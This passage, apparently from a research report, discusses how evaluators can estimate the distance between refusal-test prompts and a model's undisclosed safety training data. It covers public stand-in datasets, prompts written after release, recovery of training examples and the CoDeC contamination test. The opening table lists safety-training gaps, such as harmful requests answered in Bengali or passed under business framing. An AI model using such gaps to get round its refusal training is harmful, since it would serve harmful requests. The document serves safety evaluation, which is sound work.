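| Llama-3.1-8B answers a harmful request in Bengali | Flagged | Missed if the encoder matches translations |
| Qwen3Guard passes a harmful request in business framing | Probably flagged | Depends on whether the encoder favours the request or the framing |
| A guard rejects a harmless prompt with attack words | Flagged by closeness to attacks | Probably missed |
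| Llama 3 with StruQ refuses the second of two questions | Missed | Probably missed |
| CodeBERT gives a false alarm on repaired code from a new project | Not measured | Partly flagged, best by closeness to vulnerable code |

Flagging prompts by distance in wording would have caught more of the harmful answers, but also many prompts that the models handled well. An evaluator who flagged every non-English HarmBench prompt as distant would have found that Llama-3.1-8B responded unsafely to 33 percent of them, averaged over the nine languages. GPT-4o responded unsafely to 5 percent, hardly more than its 4 percent in English. The same cut-off can give useful warning for one model and almost none for another, so the evaluator would have to calibrate it on each model's own failures.

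## Estimating the distance when the safety training data are undisclosed

Evaluators who cannot see the safety training data can estimate a test set's distance from them by using a public safety dataset as a substitute, writing new prompts after the model's release, collecting training examples that the model reproduces, or running a statistical test of whether the model was trained on a given dataset. Each method depends on an assumption about the undisclosed data, and developers rarely disclose enough to check it.

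### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. However, providers don't have to give the exact mix of data, and they can report the total amount of text as one of three broad ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens".

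Providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of that type (such as text) used in training. Safety datasets are far too small to reach that threshold. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens. If all of them counted as public data, the threshold would be about 138 billion tokens, but the model's entire post-training data have only 1.6 billion. Providers need only give a general description of smaller public datasets and of datasets labelled by people they hired. The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and the Commission balanced that aim against protecting trade secrets.

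Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text data and names the web archive Common Crawl, but it doesn't name any safety dataset. It mentions languages from English to Breton only for the training data as a whole, so an evaluator can't tell whether the refusal training included any Breton.

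Other summaries are no more helpful. The AI Accountability Lab graded 38 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), giving mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab's grades are based on a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). That method follows the aims of the law, so even a summary with top marks might not help to measure a distance for refusal.

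Developers also publish system cards, which report a new model's test results and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks. This statement is about the model's skills, so the model could still have been trained to refuse thousands of cyber requests. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports updating its tests on tracking and surveillance to match current threats. The updated tests are probably less familiar to the model than the old ones, but the update alone doesn't show how far they are from the training data.

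Claims that a developer has removed test items from the training data are also weak evidence of distance. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the procedures disclosed for leading models and found that every named method compares wording, using n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. At best, these methods rule out copies and near copies. Newer releases often describe no procedure or refer readers to an older release.

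A developer could report distances without publishing its training prompts, for instance by giving each public test prompt's distance as a percentile of the distances among its own training prompts. The EU template doesn't require this. Publishing the distances could help attackers by showing which kinds of prompt the safety training missed, so a developer might prefer to share them only with outside evaluators.

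### Public datasets as stand-ins

The simplest substitute is a public collection of safety prompts, such as BeaverTails or WildJailbreak. If the developer really trained on the whole collection, the distance to it is an upper limit on the true distance. Let P be the public prompts, R the full safety training data, and d(t, P) the distance from a test prompt t to its nearest neighbour in P. If R contains all of P, then

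d(t, R) ≤ d(t, P)

because the other prompts in R may include a closer neighbour but can't take away the one already found. If the developer did not use P, the distance to P sets no limit on the true distance in either direction.

The table gives invented distances for two test prompts. The evaluator has only the public set, so the estimates are always 0.10 and 0.45.

| What the model really trained on | Plain question about locks | The same question in a role-play |
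|---|---|---|
| The public set | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The public set and secret role-plays | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Secret role-plays only | 0.30 | 0.08 |

If the developer added secret role-plays to the public set, both estimates are still upper limits, but the one for the role-play is far too high. If the developer used only the secret role-plays, the plain question is three times as far from the training data as the evaluator thinks. Either way, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the role-play is more distant than the plain question.

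Developers may also use only part of a public dataset. The limit still holds if they kept the test prompt's nearest neighbour, and if they kept a random half of the dataset, there is a 50 percent chance that they did. A more cautious evaluator can use the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, since the chance that the developer kept at least one of the five nearest is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. These probabilities don't apply if developers decontaminate the data against the test set, because they then delete the closest training prompts, which the limit depends on.

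The same reasoning applies to only some other measures. Adding training data cannot lower a test prompt's n-gram overlap with the reference set or the share of test prompts that have a training prompt within a fixed distance. But it can make average distances and set-level measures such as MMD rise or fall. The same is true of the difference between a prompt's distances to refused and answered examples, which seemed to matter for jailbreaks.

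An upper limit on the distance can therefore show that a test prompt is close to the safety training data, in which case "out-of-distribution" describes it poorly. It can't show that a prompt is far away, because that would require a collection containing everything in the safety training data, and an outsider can't know whether a collection is complete.

### Prompts written after the model's release

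If an evaluator writes a prompt after a model's release, the model can't have trained on that exact text unless the developer has since updated the model. But the new prompt may still paraphrase a training prompt, in which case the distance between them is close to zero. Using new prompts to measure distance therefore assumes that they differ from the training prompts in more than wording.

It can be hard to establish when the safety training data end. Anthropic reports that it collected some of the training data for Claude Opus 5 as late as July 2026, and it put the model on the EU market on July 23. A test prompt published that spring could therefore be in the training data. But the reported collection date is for the training data as a whole, so the safety data may end earlier.

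A new prompt may also not stay new. Anthropic may train on users' chats if the users allow it, so an evaluator who tests one model through an ordinary account could add the prompts to the next model's training data. It is safer to opt out of training and record where each prompt has been used.

### Training examples recovered from the model

Language models sometimes reproduce examples from their post-training data, so an evaluator might be able to collect some of the undisclosed prompts directly. Barbero and colleagues studied this in two models with published training data, so they could check what they recovered. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on about 939,000 supervised examples, and the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers.

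They sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 and found the closest fine-tuning example to each. They embedded each question and answer together as one text and counted a similarity above 0.95 as a match. They chose this threshold by hand after looking at pairs with different scores.

String matching found almost nothing in a sample of 100,000 texts. One measure was normalised Levenshtein similarity, which divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from 1. The threshold for a match was 0.9. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching would undercount the recoverable data by at least a factor of ten.

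The main reason is that trivial differences lower the string similarity a lot. In one pair, OLMo 2 reproduced a maths question but changed the multiple-choice options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while the string similarity was 0.699. Differences in length also lower it. If a model reproduces a 100-character question perfectly, but the training example continues with 150 characters of options and reasoning, turning one text into the other takes at least 150 edits. The string similarity therefore can't exceed 1 − 150/250 = 0.4.

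The embedding threshold can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is counting different prompts as the same. One pair with a score of 0.97 shares the instructions for a rounding exercise but has different numbers to round. Barbero and colleagues wanted to know whether recovered texts are useful for training, and for that purpose the two may be equivalent. In a safety audit, a similar pair might be two unrelated requests inside the same role-play, which should count as different prompts.

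They also drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero and recovered prompts from reinforcement learning, some of them word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards only the responses. Yet training had made many of the questions more likely, in some cases raising their likelihood from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. They speculate that making an answer more likely can also make its question more likely if both require similar changes to the weights.

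Training examples recovered from a model are a biased sample. OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that occurred in several versions or resembled text from earlier stages of training. Refusal examples in rare languages or unusual encodings are therefore probably among the hardest to recover. If so, distances to the recovered sample would be most exaggerated for unusual test prompts, where evaluators most need accurate distances.

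The sample can also miss much of a category. Barbero and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples and compared it with a version trained on the original data. They describe the results as comparable on seven of eight benchmarks, but on the eighth, which tests instruction following, the model trained on generated data scored 50 percent and the other scored 66 percent. They suspect that the generated data contained too few instruction-following examples. None of the benchmarks measured refusal, and the paper gives no separate recovery results for safety prompts.

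Even a confirmed match gives a looser limit than a real training prompt, because the recovered text is only similar to the original. Suppose a test prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to a recovered prompt, and the recovered prompt has a similarity of 0.95 to a real training prompt. These similarities correspond to angles of 25.8 and 18.2 degrees. The angle between the test prompt and the training prompt can be as large as the sum of these, 44 degrees, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.72. The true cosine distance is at most 0.28, although the distance to the recovered prompt is 0.10.

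The results cover only open models. The method requires control over the exact format of the model's input, which providers of closed models don't normally allow. Barbero and colleagues think an attack on closed models may be possible but did not try one. Confirming a match also requires the training data. They show texts from Qwen2.5 that look like post-training examples, but without that model's data nobody can tell a recovered example from one the model made up, and a made-up example sets no limit on the distance.

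### Testing whether the model has seen a dataset

If evaluators could reliably test whether a model was trained on a particular public dataset, they would know when the upper limit from that dataset holds. Most of these membership tests score one text at a time, usually by the probability the model assigns to it. But a model can also assign high probability to simple, predictable text it was never trained on. Developers also tend to train on very large corpora only once, so a single text may have hardly any effect on the model. Some newer methods test whole datasets instead, but they need comparison texts from the same source that weren't used in training.

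Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a dataset-level test called CoDeC that doesn't need such texts. CoDeC measures how likely the model finds each text x in the dataset, first alone and then after another text c from the same dataset:

Δ(x) = log p(x | c) − log p(x)

Both terms are averages per token. The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts for which Δ is negative. For example, if a prompt's average log-likelihood rises from −2.0 to −1.7 when another prompt comes before it, Δ is 0.3. If it falls from −1.2 to −1.3, Δ is −0.1. If Δ is negative for 85 of 100 prompts, the score is 85 percent.

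The idea is that an example from an unfamiliar dataset gives the model useful information about style and content. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with what the model has memorised. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60 percent as no evidence.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9 percent, compared with 75.7 to 89.6 percent for three likelihood-based methods. Differences between the kinds of text could explain part of the separation, because the unseen datasets included new benchmarks, books newly added to the online library Project Gutenberg and a computer log, while the training datasets included Wikipedia and scientific papers. Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing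 each dataset's score before and after fine-tuning on it. Fine-tuning four models on each of ten datasets raised that dataset's score above 90 percent every time.

Even so, a high score doesn't prove that the model trained on the dataset. After a model had trained on some MMLU questions, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Paraphrases of the test data had a similar effect. This partly helps an evaluator measure distance, because a high score may indicate that the training data contained something similar. But the score can't establish the upper limit, which requires the actual prompts.

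Large models can get low contamination scores even on data they trained on. Zawalski and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2.5 deliberately trained it on the training questions from GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored 99 percent on those questions, but the 72-billion-parameter one scored only 45 percent, which is no evidence of contamination by the paper's own thresholds. Zawalski and colleagues argue that larger models rely less on memorisation. If so, a low score for a large commercial model is weak evidence that its developer didn't train it on a dataset.

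Heavy post-training can cause false alarms instead. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored above 99 percent on every dataset. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to its intensive training for chat and reasoning, which made it poor at predicting ordinary text. Comparing several models on the same dataset helps identify such cases, and the researchers recommend including at least one that can't have seen the data.

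On yearly competition problems, the median CoDeC scores of six models were only 5 to 15 percentage points lower for the years after the models' training data ended. New problems in an established series may still closely resemble a model's training data, so a recent date is weak evidence that a prompt is far from that data.

The validation datasets include tests of social bias and of reward models, but no dedicated set of harmful prompts for testing refusal. Such prompts could cause problems for CoDeC because it ignores the first ten tokens of each text, and many harmful prompts are hardly longer than that. It also gives datasets of nearly identical texts scores close to zero whether or not the model trained on them, so jailbreaks built from one template might look unseen even if the developer trained on them all.

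It is also unclear how sensitive CoDeC is to ordinary safety training, which usually teaches the model to predict responses but not prompts. Base models and their chat versions typically got very similar scores. This may be because the developers didn't use the tested benchmarks in post-training, or because CoDeC barely detects what a model learns then. A direct check would compare the scores for known safety training prompts before and after safety training.

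### A validation with known distances

A fully open model would make it possible to test all these substitutes against the true distance. Suitable candidates include *Olmo 3* and the two models described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, whose developers also release post-training datasets. One team would hide the safety data and a second team would try to estimate the distances without it:

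1. The first team chooses an encoder and a set of test prompts, and calculates each prompt's true distance to the nearest refused and answered training examples.
2. The second team receives the model, the encoder, the test prompts and a collection of public datasets. In different rounds, this collection contains none, a quarter, half or all of the real safety data.
3. The second team estimates each distance, gives an upper limit where it believes one holds, and judges which of the public datasets the model trained on.
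4. The first team compares these answers with the truth.

The first team should hide whole sources instead of random prompts. With random prompts, the public half would contain prompts closely related to those in the hidden half, making the task much easier than with a real undisclosed dataset. Since the second team could recognise or look up published data, a stricter version would use an open base model trained on new safety data that only the first team has seen.

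The estimates can be useful even if they are all too high. If three test prompts have true distances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, estimates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 are each 0.20 too high but rank the prompts correctly, which is enough to check whether the model fails more often on more distant prompts. Estimates of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.30 are closer on average but put the last two prompts in the wrong order. The teams should therefore report the rank correlation as well as the average error, along with how often the claimed upper limits hold.

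They should also measure how well the true and the estimated distances each predict the model's refusals. If only the true distances predict refusals well, the substitute has lost information needed to predict them.

The test would need models of several sizes, because CoDeC scores tend to fall as models grow. The Nemotron 3.5 models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, would be a start. The test should also include safety datasets that the models certainly did not train on, to measure false alarms. Good results would still not guarantee accurate estimates for a closed model, whose safety data may be larger, more varied or less like any public dataset. To check the estimates, the model's developer would have to run the same comparison on the undisclosed data.
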